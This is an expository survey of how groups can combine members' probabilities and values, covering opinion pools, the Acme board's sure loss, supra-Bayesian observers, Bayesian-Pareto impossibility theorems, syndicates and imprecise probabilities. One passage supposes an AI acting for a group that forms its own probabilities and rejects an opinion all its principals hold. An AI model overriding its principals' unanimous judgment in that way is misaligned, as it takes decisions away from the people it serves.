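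Elkin and Pettigrew think weights should change in this way. They imagine two equally expert racegoers, Daniel and Fang. Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. If the newspaper reports that Sugar won, Daniel has the better record, so his opinion about today's race should count for more.

But the repaired pool requires a record of the updated weights. An outsider who met Ann and Ben after they had learnt the evidence could not tell from their opinions about states 1 and 2 that Ann should now have more than twice Ben's weight. A member who gives a probability of 0 to something that then happens also permanently loses all influence. This is easier to accept if the weights measure expertise than if Ben got half the weight because he is one of the two people the group represents.

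### The Acme board

*Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak, 2014) shows how a group can lose money if it keeps its weights fixed. In its example, the board of a fictional company, Acme Corp, averages its directors' opinions afresh before each decision. Half the directors give an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory a 1/3 chance, and the other half think the reverse. All the directors consider the two outcomes independent.

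A stockbroker offers the board a $20,000 bet that pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Both halves of the board put the chance of this at 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. Everyone therefore values the bet at about $20,560, and the board accepts.

A year later the anvil factory has failed, so the first bet will pay only if the balloon factory succeeds. The broker offers, for $18,000, a second bet that pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails. The directors still disagree about balloons, so the average of their probabilities is 1/2, the second bet appears to be worth $18,500, and the board accepts again. It has now paid $38,000 and will collect $37,000 whatever happens. If the anvil factory had succeeded instead, the broker would have offered a bet on the success of the balloon factory, at the same price and with the same result. She could announce her whole plan beforehand, and the board's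 rule would still require every purchase.

Neither half of the board would face a certain loss if it bet on its own opinions, because each would turn down one of the two possible follow-up bets. The board has a single account, so the company can't spread the loss across separate ones as the two duellists could.

The mistake is in the second average. When the board first pools its opinions, it gives a probability of 2/9 to both factories succeeding, 2/9 to both failing, and 5/18 to each of the two mixed outcomes. These probabilities make the factories' outcomes correlated, although every director thinks they are independent. If anvils fail, the probability that balloons succeed should rise from 1/2 to 5/9, and the second bet is worth only about $16,440. The correlation is reasonable because the failure of anvils is evidence in favour of the directors who predicted it, and those directors also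 expect balloons to succeed. The board ignores this evidence when it goes back to weighting the directors equally.

Failing to preserve independence is not always a flaw in a pool. Russell and colleagues mention Wagner's example of two people who disagree about a die. One thinks the die is fair, and therefore considers "even" and "a multiple of three" independent. The other thinks it is loaded, but in a way that happens to leave the two events independent. It is hard to see why the group should preserve that coincidence. Dietrich and List would preserve independence only where it reflects what the members believe about causes.

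### Which rules avoid the loss?

Russell and colleagues look for a rule that would protect the board. They assume that the group's opinion depends only on its members' current opinions, and they require it to change by conditionalisation whenever the members all learn the same thing. They also require that the group's opinion not depend on which member holds which opinion. It is hard for a rule to meet these conditions and also respect agreement among the members.

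One of their proofs uses a group of two. The first member gives three states probabilities of 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7, and the second gives them 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7. If the rule treats all members alike and all states alike, the group must give states 1 and 2 the same probability, since swapping both the members and the two states changes nothing. If the group also accepts the 2/7 on which the members agree, its probabilities must be 5/14, 5/14 and 4/14. Everyone then learns that state 1 is false. Conditionalisation gives the group 5/9 for state 2 and 4/9 for state 3. But the first member now gives these states 2/3 and 1/3, and the second gives them 1/3 and 2/3, so the same symmetry requires the group to give each state 1/2. A different proof reaches the same impossibility for groups of two without assuming that the rule treats all states alike.

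Under the geometric pool, Acme keeps its money because the board refuses the first bet, which every director wants to take. The pool gives each of the four combinations of success and failure a probability of 1/4, so the chance that exactly one factory succeeds is 1/2. The bet is then worth $18,500, less than its price.

Russell and colleagues also explain how conditionalising leads to this pool. A group that conditionalises must calculate the ratio of its probabilities for two states from its members' ratios for those states alone, because everyone might learn that every other state is false. The ratio of state 1 to state 3 is the ratio of 1 to 2 times the ratio of 2 to 3, so the group's formula must preserve products. If the formula is also continuous and treats all states alike, it must multiply the members' ratios together, each raised to some fixed power. Those powers are the weights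 of a geometric pool, and they must sum to 1 only if the group must also adopt any opinion that all its members share.

Dietrich (2016), in *A Theory Of Bayesian Groups*, refines this result. At least one weight must be positive, and there must be some state that no member rules out. If Ann is certain of state 1 and Ben is certain of state 2, every product is 0 and there is nothing to rescale. A rule that also covers such cases and meets the other conditions can only follow one member. In Dietrich's 2021 theorem, which brings in values, the group also pools its beliefs geometrically.

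Continuity matters here because some rules conditionalise correctly while ignoring almost everything the members think. For example, a group could choose one probability function at the start and conditionalise it on whatever its members are certain of. Ann and Ben could then change all their opinions about the three states without changing the group's opinion, unless one of them became certain of something.

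Russell and colleagues conclude that groups should stop pooling opinions one proposition at a time, and that the geometric pool may be a much better way to compromise than simple averaging. But they also say a group does better if it averages its members' initial opinions and then updates on the evidence. This method is equivalent to the linear pool with Raiffa's changing weights. Their impossibility results don't apply to it because it uses the members' past opinions as well as their current ones.

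With those weights, Acme accepts the first bet, as all its directors want. After anvils fail, the directors who expected this have a weight of 2/3 and the board's probability for balloons is 5/9, so Acme declines the second bet. It avoids a guaranteed loss without overruling any unanimous opinion of its directors.

The same holds for any group whose members share a utility function and differ only in their probabilities. A linear pool gives each option an expected utility equal to the weighted average of the members' expected utilities for it. If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group, whatever the weights. A group can therefore be a Bayesian agent and satisfy the ex ante Pareto condition when its members disagree only about facts. Harsanyi's group can do so when its members disagree only about values, but neither case covers the duellists, who disagreed about both.

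### If everyone says 70%

A group can be wrong to adopt a probability that all its members agree on. Dietrich (2004), in *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information*, asks what a group should think if every member gives a hypothesis a probability of 70%. If they all have the same evidence, 70% is a sensible answer. But if Ann and Ben both started at 50%, and each then found a separate piece of evidence that raised this to 70%, they have more evidence between them than either has alone, so the group should be more than 70% confident.

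The increase is easiest to calculate in odds. Ann's evidence raised her odds from 1:1 to 7:3, multiplying them by 7/3, and Ben's did the same. If the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true, together they multiply the original odds by 49/9, which gives a probability of about 84%. Ten members with separate evidence of the same strength would bring the group to 99.98%.

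The answer also depends on where the members started:

| Probability that both members started with | Group's probability when each now says 70% |
|---|---|
| 25% | 94% |
| 50% | 84% |
| 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 38% |

In the last row, Ann and Ben each found evidence against the hypothesis. The two findings together are stronger evidence against it than either is alone, so the group's probability is well below the figure they both gave.

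In Dietrich's formula, the group multiplies its members' current probabilities for each state, divides by their shared starting probability once for every member after the first, and rescales. It divides because each member's current probability already includes the starting one, which should count only once. This is the multiplicative pool, with P₀ chosen to remove the extra copies. Members report only their probabilities before and after seeing their evidence, so they never have to describe the evidence itself, which may be too complicated to explain.

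Dietrich and List prove that only multiplicative pools give the same group opinion whether a member learns something privately before the group pools or tells everyone afterwards. The proof starts with P₀, the group's opinion when every member gives all states equal probability. It then gives the members their actual opinions one at a time, treating each opinion as evidence that moved its holder away from equal probabilities. Because private and shared evidence must have the same effect on the group's opinion, each step must multiply that opinion by the member's probabilities.

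All this assumes that the members' evidence is separate. If Ann and Ben read the same newspaper article, the formula counts it twice. Dietrich has a more complicated, step-by-step method for groups in which some members share evidence that others lack, but it requires the group to know who shares what. The question of shared evidence also arises for anyone who pools the forecasts of language models trained on similar text.

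### Can one rule handle both kinds of evidence?

The linear pool with fixed weights does badly when only one member learns something. If Ann alone discovers that state 3 is false, the equal average gives it a probability of 0.3, because Ben still gives it 0.6. The geometric pool gives state 3 a probability of 0, since any product with a 0 in it is 0.

Less conclusive evidence causes more trouble. Suppose Ann and Ben both read a report that is half as likely to appear if state 3 is true as if either of the other states is true. The geometric pool lowers the probability of state 3 from 0.293 to 0.172, whether they pool before or after updating. The multiplicative pool lowers it from 0.25 to 0.143 if they pool before updating, but to 0.077 if they each update first, because it then counts the one report twice.

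If only Ann reads the report, the multiplicative pool gives the correct 0.143 in either order. The geometric pool is now wrong because it counts Ann's evidence at only half its strength. It gives state 3 a probability of 0.227, whereas conditionalising the group's own opinion would give 0.172.

Dietrich proved in 2016 that no pool defined on the members' current opinions can handle both shared and private reports. The weights must sum to 1 for a shared report to be counted once, but every member needs a weight of 1 for a private report to have its full force. He points out that this conflict arises only because the group has no probability for the report. If the group's list of states specified whether the report appears, reading it would mean learning that an event had occurred. A geometric pool that gives every member some weight can handle that, whether one member learns it or everyone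 does. But a group that votes on its probabilities can't vote on every report that might appear, so a real committee will often face the problem.

### Opinions as evidence for one observer

In 1974, the decision analyst Peter Morris imagined a single Bayesian observer who treats the members' opinions as data, instead of choosing a formula to combine them. She starts with her own probability for each state and a view about how likely the members are to say various things if that state is true. She then conditionalises on what they actually say. Statisticians call this the supra-Bayesian approach.

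Suppose such an observer starts at 50%, then hears Ann and Ben both say 70%. If she thinks each is 7/3 times as likely to say this when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, and that they investigated separately, she reaches 84%, the same figure Dietrich's formula gives. If she thinks Ben copied Ann, she stops at 70%. If she has instead found that both say 70% about everything, she learns nothing and stays at 50%, even though both gave a higher figure. She uses conditionalisation in all three cases, whereas a pool would need a different formula for each.

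Dietrich and List accept that a committed Bayesian may regard this method as the only rational one, but they doubt that it is practical. The observer needs a probability for every possible combination of opinions in every possible state, and it is unclear where these probabilities would come from or how a group would agree on them. If Ann and Ben each think the other careless, they will want different observers, and they will have to combine their views about reliability before they can combine their views about the original question.

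Dietrich's more basic objection is that a group's beliefs should not depend on an outsider. An AI built to act for a group could itself be the observer, and it might judge its principals' reliability better than they can. It would then form its own probabilities, using theirs as part of the evidence, and could reject an opinion they all held. Acme's directors want only profit, so they would have little reason to complain if such an AI turned down the broker's first bet because it had more information about anvils than they did. The geometric pool turns down the same bet without using any information the directors lack.

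## Proofs that a group cannot be both Bayesian and respectful of unanimity, 1968 to 1998

When members share beliefs, a group can add up their utilities, and when they share values, it can average their probabilities. When they share neither, doing both can overrule a unanimous preference, as it did in the duel. Howard Raiffa gave the classic example of this problem in 1968, in which a decision-maker with no opinions of his own consults a panel of experts.

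*Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty* gives a modified version of Raiffa's example, with two people, whom we can call Ann and Ben, and two options, F and G:

| | Probability of state 1 | F in state 1 | F in state 2 | G in state 1 | G in state 2 | Expected utility of F | Expected utility of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.2 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Ben | 0.7 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
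| Average | 0.45 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6.0 | 4.45 |

Ann and Ben both prefer G, but the averages favour F. Pooling their beliefs differently would not help, because F has the higher average utility in both states. But if Ben had 80% of the weight on both beliefs and utilities, the group would value F at 5.28 and G at 5.56, so it would choose G. The example therefore rules out only some weights, and a theorem is needed to show that no weights work for every choice the group might face.

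Both requirements are hard to give up. Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, describes an insurer who asks a panel of experts which version of a new policy to sell. The insurer doesn't know how to measure the experts' probabilities, so he can only ask which versions they prefer. If they all prefer one version to another, he seems to have every reason to agree with them. He is also a single person with a business to run, so it seems natural to hold him to the same standard of rationality as the experts.

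### A short proof

Suppose, as in Harsanyi's theorem, that the group can mix its options into lotteries and is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Harsanyi's argument still works when the members use different probabilities, so the group must value each option at a weighted sum of their expected utilities. We can set everyone's utility for some one outcome at 0, which removes the constants. With two members, getting outcome x in state s then contributes

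w₁p₁(s)u₁(x) + w₂p₂(s)u₂(x)

to the group's total. In a Bayesian group the same contribution is p(s)u(x), the group's probability for the state times its utility for the outcome. The sum must therefore factor into a product.

If the group gets x in every state, the probabilities add up to 1 and drop out, which leaves u(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x). Putting this into the product and rearranging gives

w₁[p(s) − p₁(s)]u₁(x) + w₂[p(s) − p₂(s)]u₂(x) = 0

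for every state and every outcome. Now suppose that the two members' utilities are not simply rescaled or reversed versions of each other. Then a fixed combination of them can equal 0 for every outcome only if both multipliers are 0. Any member whose weight is not 0 must therefore have exactly the group's probabilities. If the two members have different probabilities, only one of them can have any weight, and the group takes its beliefs and its values from that person alone. This is the two-person case of a proof that Mongin gives for larger groups.

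For an illustration, let Ann give the two states probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and let Ben give them 0.1 and 0.9. Ann wants outcome A, which is worth 1 to her, and puts B at 0. Ben's utilities are the reverse. With a weight of 1 each, the contributions to the group's total are:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The group prefers A in state 1 and B in state 2 because, like the ex ante group in the duel, it favours each member in the state that member expects. A single utility function can't produce this pattern, because it gives the same ranking of A and B in every state.

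The proof excludes reversed utilities because a group whose two members have exactly opposed values over only two outcomes can be Bayesian and still respect unanimity. If Ann's weight is 10 and Ben's is 1, A beats B by 8.9 in state 1 and by 0.1 in state 2. These numbers do factor into the probabilities and utilities of a Bayesian agent, one with Ann's values and a probability of about 0.99 for state 1. Ben's only influence is to push the group's beliefs further away from his own.

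A third outcome closes the loophole. Suppose C is worth 0.6 to both of them. With the same weights, the contributions of A, B and C are 9, 0.1 and 5.46 in state 1, and 1, 0.9 and 1.14 in state 2. The group now prefers A in state 1 and C in state 2. Even if Ann had a much larger weight, so that the group ranked the three outcomes in the same order in both states, C would lie at a different point between A and B in each state, which would affect the group's choices between lotteries. The mismatch disappears only when one of them has no weight.

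### Only a dictator, or no rule at all

How bad the result is depends on how much unanimity the group has to respect. For two members who differ in both beliefs and values, excluding reversed values, Mongin's results are as follows:

| What the group must respect | Which Bayesian groups remain |
|---|---|
| Unanimous indifference | One member's beliefs, with that member's values or their exact reverse |
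| Unanimous strict preference | One member's beliefs and values |
| Any preference that some member has and nobody opposes | None |

The first row includes reversed values because respect for indifference alone allows the group to give a member negative weight, and the group then wants the opposite of what that member wants. Strong Pareto, in the last row, rules out even dictatorship. Suppose the group copies Ann's preferences. When Ann is indifferent between two options and Ben is not, strong Pareto requires the group to side with Ben, but a group that copies Ann is indifferent. The group could let Ben break Ann's ties, but then no improvement for Ben, however large, could make up for the slightest loss to Ann. That violates continuity, so the group would no longer be maximising expected utility.

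In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered general procedures that form a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs, and its values only from their values. They required the procedure to adopt any belief that all members shared and to make Pareto optimal decisions, meaning that no alternative was better for some members and worse for none. They proved that any such procedure must always take the group's beliefs from the same member.

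The factorisation makes this easy to see for two people. Whenever Ann and Ben differ in both beliefs and values, the group has to copy one of them completely. If the group has Ann's values, then as long as Ann's and Ben's values stay fixed, it keeps hers however their beliefs change, because its values can't depend on anyone's beliefs. It must therefore keep copying Ann's beliefs too. Its beliefs can't depend on anyone's values either, so it keeps using hers even if Ann and Ben change what they want.

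In 1989 Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish reached much the same conclusion without assuming that a group settles its beliefs separately from its values. That assumption is open to question, since perhaps the group should consider whose values are at stake before it decides what to believe. They took two particular Bayesians who differ in both beliefs and values, and showed that the only Bayesians whose preferences respect all those the two share are the two themselves.

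*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin 1995) extended the analysis to groups of any size and to Savage's theory. Savage's axioms let an agent divide any event into parts as improbable as it likes, and Mongin's proof uses these divisions where the short proof mixes lotteries.

Larger groups need further conditions, which the working paper of the same name, Mongin (1993), sets out in more detail. Roughly, the members' probabilities or utilities are independent if none of them is a combination of the others. If the probabilities are independent, the group must adopt one member's values, and strong Pareto again leaves no solution unless the members' utilities all match. If the utilities are independent, the group must adopt one member's beliefs, and strong Pareto leaves no solution unless the members' probabilities all match.

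Without independence, a compromise may exist. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara give state 1 of two possible states probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and Cara's utility for each outcome is the sum of Ann's and Ben's. If the group adds up their expected utilities with weights of 1, 4 and 2, the state 1 terms sum to Ann's utility plus twice Ben's, and the state 2 terms sum to double that. The group is therefore Bayesian, with a probability of 1/3 for state 1 and a utility function that counts Ben's utility twice as much as Ann's. It satisfies strong Pareto without adopting any one member's probabilities or utilities, even though all three disagree about both facts and values.

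So a Bayesian compromise is sometimes possible even when members disagree about both probabilities and utilities. But this group has to choose weights that fit its members' opinions. If Cara's probability for state 1 rose to 0.25, weights of 1, 4 and 2 would no longer work. A rule that fixes the weights in advance, according to how much each person's interests should count, would work only by luck.

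Harsanyi had a different way to avoid the problem. He held that rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs, so they disagree only because they know different things. Robert Aumann later proved that if Bayesians start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities are common knowledge, those current probabilities must be equal. (Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) On this view, the members should talk until they agree, and then Harsanyi's original theorem applies.

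*Agents in Discord* replies that a group often has to decide before its disagreements are resolved, and may be unable to get the information it needs. Aumann's result also doesn't apply to people who started with different probabilities. Harsanyi's view is most promising for a group with plenty of time and evidence. It is little help to a group that must decide quickly, such as two gentlemen who are due to duel at dawn.

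Kadane and MacEachern (2014), in *Toward Rational Social Decisions*, call Bayesian decision theory "profoundly personalistic" and conclude that attempts to extend it to several decision-makers have generally failed. They then study Bayesians who act in sequence, where the earlier ones care about what the later ones will do. In some cases, but not all, a single Bayesian can stand in for the whole sequence.

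### Letting the group's values vary with the state

Ann and Ben's group wanted A in state 1 and B in state 2. If utilities may vary with the state, the group's weighted sum is a legitimate expected utility. Economists already use state-dependent utilities for individuals, particularly in the theory of insurance. In the standard example, the agent lives in one state and dies in the other, and nobody expects money to be worth the same to him in both.

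This freedom removes the paradox. The group can add up its members' contributions state by state, with any positive weights. This weighted sum satisfies independence and every Pareto condition, including strong Pareto, whatever the members believe and want. Mongin also proves the converse, that a group that respects unanimous indifference must use a weighted sum of this kind.

But the group's choices no longer determine its probabilities. Here are two descriptions of the group in which Ann and Ben each have a weight of 1:

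| Probability of state 1 | A in state 1 | B in state 1 | A in state 2 | B in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 | 1 | 9 |

When we multiply each utility by the probability of its state, both rows give the same four contributions as before, 0.9 and 0.1 in state 1 and 0.1 and 0.9 in state 2. The two descriptions therefore always lead to the same choice. With suitable utilities, any other probability of state 1 strictly between 0 and 1 would also lead to the same choices. Mongin writes that "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox", because the group's preferences don't support any one of these probabilities over another.

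It is also odd that the group's utility for A depends on the state. A person may want money less in a state where he is dead because of what that state is like, but nothing about state 1 makes A better for Ann or Ben than it is in state 2.

In 1998 Mongin tested whether the escape still works if the group must also have definite probabilities. He used a method that Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind had proposed in 1983 for individuals with state-dependent utilities. We ask the agent what it would choose if it gave the states stipulated probabilities, such as one half each. Because we know those probabilities, we can infer its utilities in each state from its answers, and then its real probabilities from its real choices. The method assumes that the agent's preferences within any one state stay the same in the thought experiment. Mongin doubts that people can always make sense of preferences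 based on probabilities they don't hold, but he thinks the alternatives have problems at least as serious.

The group now has to respect unanimity in both its real and its hypothetical choices. If everyone uses the same stipulated probabilities, its utility for an outcome in a given state must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities for it there, much as in Harsanyi's theorem. Let vᵢ be member i's weight in this sum, and wᵢ the weight in the group's real choices. Comparing the two sums shows that, in any state where the members' utilities are independent,

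vᵢp(s) = wᵢpᵢ(s)

for each member. Across all such states, the group's probabilities must therefore keep the same proportions as those of one member. If Ann thinks one of these states three times as likely as another, and the group follows Ann, it must think so too. With strong Pareto, all the members must already agree on these proportions.

The impossibility has returned, but it applies only to some states of the world. Mongin imagines two holidaymakers. In good weather, the adventurous one prefers rock climbing to canoeing and doesn't care whether he picnics or swims, while the quiet one cares only about the choice between a picnic and a swim. In bad weather, both are indifferent among all four activities. Because their preferences differ only in good weather, the theorem limits the group's beliefs about different kinds of good weather but not about bad weather.

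A matching result holds for values. Suppose that the group's preferences and each member's preferences stay the same across some set of states, and that the members' relative probabilities for those states are independent. Then the group must adopt one member's utilities in those states. So the group might have to take its beliefs about some states from one person and its values in other states from someone else. For the holidaymakers, excellent weather and fair weather might form such a set. Independence is more likely when the set contains more states, but then it is less plausible that nobody's preferences change across it.

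Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991), in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, found that two people can reach a compromise only under very restrictive conditions, even when utilities may vary with the state and we can identify them. Under strong Pareto, Mongin's version requires that, for each state, the two people either give it the same probability or have the same preferences in it.

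With three members, a Bayesian group can sometimes respect unanimity without copying anyone's beliefs or values. In one of Mongin's examples there are three states, and each member rules out a different one and divides his confidence equally between the other two. The group gives each state a probability of 1/3 and respects unanimity in both its real and its hypothetical choices. This is possible because, in every state, each member's utilities are a combination of the other two's.

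Mongin concludes that state-dependence is not a reliable way out of the paradox, although it does not lead straight back to the original impossibility. With some reservations, he would rather weaken the ex ante Pareto condition, as several economists have since tried to do, than stop requiring the group to be Bayesian. Other theorists have kept unanimity and allowed the group a set of probability functions instead of one.

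### Members who can share a payoff

In the same year as Raiffa's example, the economist Robert Wilson described a more favourable case, the syndicate, which is a group that must make a joint decision under uncertainty and will divide the resulting payoff among its members. Investors in a shared venture are one example, though Pratt and Zeckhauser think the problem has much broader implications than the word "syndicate" suggests.

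Suppose Ann still gives state 1 a probability of 0.9 and Ben still gives it 0.1, but each now cares only about their own money. Each person's utility is the logarithm of the amount they have, so an extra dollar matters less the more they have. A contract that maximises the sum of their expected utilities gives Ann 90% of the payoff in state 1 and 10% in state 2, and gives Ben the rest. Both prefer this to an equal split because each gets the larger share in the state they think is more likely.

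When choosing between projects, the pair then acts as a Bayesian agent with logarithmic utility and a probability of 0.5 for each state. For example, it values a project that pays $100 in state 1 and $400 in state 2 the same as a certain $200. In *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*, Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981) also find that the group's beliefs are the average of its members' beliefs in a similar case with a continuous range of states.

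This average depends on the contract the members make. If the contract gave Ann's expected utility twice the weight of Ben's, the group's probability for state 1 would be 0.63.

In an efficient contract, if we multiply a member's weight by their probability for a state and by the extra utility they would get from another dollar in that state, we get the same value for every member. Wilson showed that the group has a probability function and a utility function exactly when this common value is the product of two factors, one that depends only on the state and one that depends only on the total payoff. In Ann and Ben's contract with equal weights, the common value is 1 divided by the total payoff in both states, so the condition holds. This condition closely resembles the factorisation in the short proof, but here the outcome is a total that the members will divide.

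Amershi and Stoeckenius also give a case where the condition fails. One member again has logarithmic utility, but the other's utility is the square root of the money. Under the contract they consider, nearly all of a small total goes to the first member and nearly all of a very large one to the second. The syndicate's choices therefore nearly follow the first member's beliefs when the stakes are small and the second's when they are very large, so no single probability function fits all its choices.

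Wilson also claimed that, when members' beliefs differ, a syndicate is Bayesian if and only if its sharing rule is linear, meaning that within each state every extra dollar is divided in the same proportions. Ann and Ben's rule is linear, since in state 1, for example, they split every dollar 90 to 10. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) corrected Wilson in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, showing that linear sharing guarantees a Bayesian syndicate but isn't always necessary for one.

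The counterexample in their earlier draft has three members. Two have logarithmic utility and different beliefs. The third has square-root utility, and his beliefs equal the average of theirs. The first two can act together as one Bayesian agent, which has the same beliefs as the third member and differs from him only in its attitude to risk. All three can therefore form a Bayesian syndicate, but they don't share linearly. The third member gets 1 when the total is 2, 4 when it is 6 and 9 when it is 12.

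This syndicate depends on a coincidence of beliefs. The second and third members could not form a Bayesian syndicate by themselves, so the first can't negotiate with them as a single partner with one set of beliefs. Amershi and Stoeckenius proved that linear sharing is necessary if every subgroup must be able to act as a single Bayesian agent. It is also necessary if the group must remain Bayesian whatever its members come to believe.

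Wilson's syndicates are consistent with the impossibility theorems because a syndicate ranks only total payoffs, and the contract sets how they are divided. If Ann and Ben's group also had to rank the divisions, it would prefer to give Ann most of the money in state 1 and Ben most of it in state 2. This is the same state-dependence as before, but in a syndicate it is in the contract instead of the group's ranking.

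Syndicates also violate Hylland and Zeckhauser's requirement that beliefs and values be kept separate. Suppose Ann's probability for state 1 is 0.9, Ben's is 0.5, and the group gives their expected utilities equal weight. The group's probability is then 0.70 if both have logarithmic utility but 0.67 if both have square-root utility, even though Ann's and Ben's own probabilities are the same in both cases.

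A syndicate also needs something that its members can divide differently in different states. Investors can divide profits this way, but a town that must build either a library or a pool can't give Ann most of the library in one state and Ben most of the pool in another. Its residents would need some other good, such as money, to compensate each other with.

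## Groups without a single probability function, from 1989

A town that can't compensate its residents can still respect everything they agree on if it gives up the completeness axiom and leaves the options they disagree about unranked. In 1989, Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved that any Bayesian compromise between two people who differ in both beliefs and values must go against some preference they share. They concluded that a cooperative group should adopt only the preferences its members have in common.

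*Extending Bayesian Theory to Cooperative Groups* (Seidenfeld, 2012) introduces sets of probabilities after showing that the linear pool gives different results depending on whether members update before or after pooling. A group avoids this problem if it keeps the set of its members' probability functions and conditionalises each one, because it ends up with the same set whether the evidence arrives before or after it collects their opinions. If the set leaves out the averages between those functions, it also preserves any independence that all the members accept.

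### One decision under three rules

Suppose Ann and Ben share a utility function and disagree only about how likely it is that the town's demand for books will be high. Ann puts the probability at 0.8 and Ben puts it at 0.3. The town can build a library, hire a mobile one or do nothing.

| Option | Utility if demand is high | Utility if demand is low | Ann's expected utility | Ben's expected utility | Average of best and worst |
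|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 10 | −6 | 6.8 | −1.2 | 2.8 |
| Mobile library | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the unanimity rule, the town prefers one option to another only if it is better under every function in the town's set. The town prefers the mobile library to nothing, but has no preference between the mobile library and the permanent one. If it must choose, the rule only lets it rule out doing nothing. This differs from indifference. If the town were indifferent between the libraries, taking 0.5 off the value of the permanent one would make it prefer the mobile one. But Ann would still want the permanent library and Ben still wouldn't, so the town would still have no preference. The economist Truman Bewley, who developed a theory of such incomplete preferences, suggested that an agent keep to the status quo unless some alternative is better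 under every function. The town would then stay with whichever library it had already planned.

The worst-case rule scores each option by its lowest expected utility across the set. The permanent library scores −1.2 and the mobile one 1.6, so the town hires the mobile library. This rule always gives an answer, but it lets the most pessimistic member decide what each option is worth. It also violates independence. The lowest expected utility is 0.3 for a ticket that pays 1 if demand is high, and 0.2 for a ticket that pays 1 if demand is low. A fair coin toss between the two tickets is worth 0.5 to both Ann and Ben, so the town prefers the toss to either ticket.

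The third rule takes a weighted average of each option's worst and best cases. With equal weights, the permanent library scores 2.8 and the mobile one 2.1, but the mobile one scores higher if the worst case gets more than 60% of the weight. The town has to choose that weight itself, and Ann and Ben will probably disagree about it.

### Which probabilities belong in the set?

A group could represent its opinion by the set of all weighted averages of its members' probabilities, but this set doesn't reflect how many members hold each view. *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions* (Crès, Gilboa and Vieille, 2010; journal version 2011) gives the example of ten experts, nine of whom put an event's probability at 0.4 and one at 0.1. The averages range from 0.1 to 0.4, as they would if nine experts had said 0.1 and one had said 0.4.

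Their solution is to let the group use a limited set of weightings. If each expert's weight can be anything from 5% to 20%, the first panel gives a range of 0.34 to 0.385, and the second gives 0.115 to 0.16. A group that allows only one weighting uses a linear pool.

In their theorem, the experts share a utility function, but each may hold a set of probabilities, and everyone, including the group, uses the worst-case rule. Under the main axiom, if every expert values an option at least as highly as a particular weighted average of their own values for several other options, the group must value it at least as highly as the same weighted average of its own values. This holds exactly when there is a set of weightings of the experts for which the group's value for any option is the lowest weighted average of the experts' values. The group therefore needs to know only how much each expert values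 an option, not the probabilities behind that value.

Ordinary unanimity would allow a group to be more precise than any of its experts. Suppose one expert thinks the probability of state 1 is at least 0.5, and another thinks it is at most 0.5. If the group accepts only the probabilities that both consider possible, it will be sure that the probability is exactly 0.5. This respects every unanimous preference, but Crès and colleagues think the group's confidence has little justification, because neither expert is nearly that precise. Their axiom rules it out. A ticket that pays 1 in state 1 has a worst-case expected value of 0.5 for the first expert and 0 for the second, and a ticket that pays 1 in state 2 has 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Each expert's average for the two tickets is 0.25, so each considers a certain 0.25 just as good as that average. The group values both tickets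 at 0.5, so it considers a certain 0.25 worse than its own average.

In *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, Hill (2018) derives the same sets of weightings from ordinary unanimity, but requires a single rule to work for any opinions the experts might have. The rule must also calculate the value of each option using only the experts' values for that option. Taking the overlap of the experts' sets of probability functions fails as a general rule because the sets sometimes don't overlap.

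### Members who also want different things

*Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) allows members to differ in their values as well. In its example, the European Commission must choose a climate policy for France and Britain. Under this policy, the French government considers any probability from 10% to 50% plausible for warming of at least 4°C, and the British government any probability from 40% to 60%. Each government definitely prefers one policy to another only if the first has higher expected utility at every probability in that government's range. The Pareto condition requires the Commission to share any definite preference that both governments have.

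The theorem assumes that each member ranks some pair of outcomes that all the others are indifferent between. The group satisfies the condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, with no negative weights, and its set contains only probabilities that every member with a positive weight considers plausible. The Commission must therefore stay between 40% and 50%. It can be more certain than either government, and could even settle on 45% and become a Bayesian agent. This is possible because a government with a wide range has few definite preferences for the Commission to respect.

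If the French range were 10% to 30%, the two ranges would not overlap, and the Commission would have to give one government no weight. Bayesian members are an extreme case, because each considers only one probability function plausible. When these functions all differ, the group must copy one member, so giving the group a set of probabilities doesn't help while it still has a single utility function.

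In the modified version of Raiffa's example, F has the higher average utility in both states. A group with the averaged utilities therefore prefers F whatever probability functions are in its set, although Ann and Ben both prefer G. To respect their preference, the group has to keep each person's probabilities together with that person's utilities. It can't combine Ann's probabilities with Ben's utilities, for example, because F would then have an expected utility of 7.6 and G only 3.4.

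This fits Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish's conclusion. The group they had in mind holds Ann's pair and Ben's pair, with no pairs in between. Such a group respects unanimity almost by definition, since its preferences are just the ones all its members share. In 1995 they published axioms under which an incomplete ranking corresponds to a set of probability and utility pairs.

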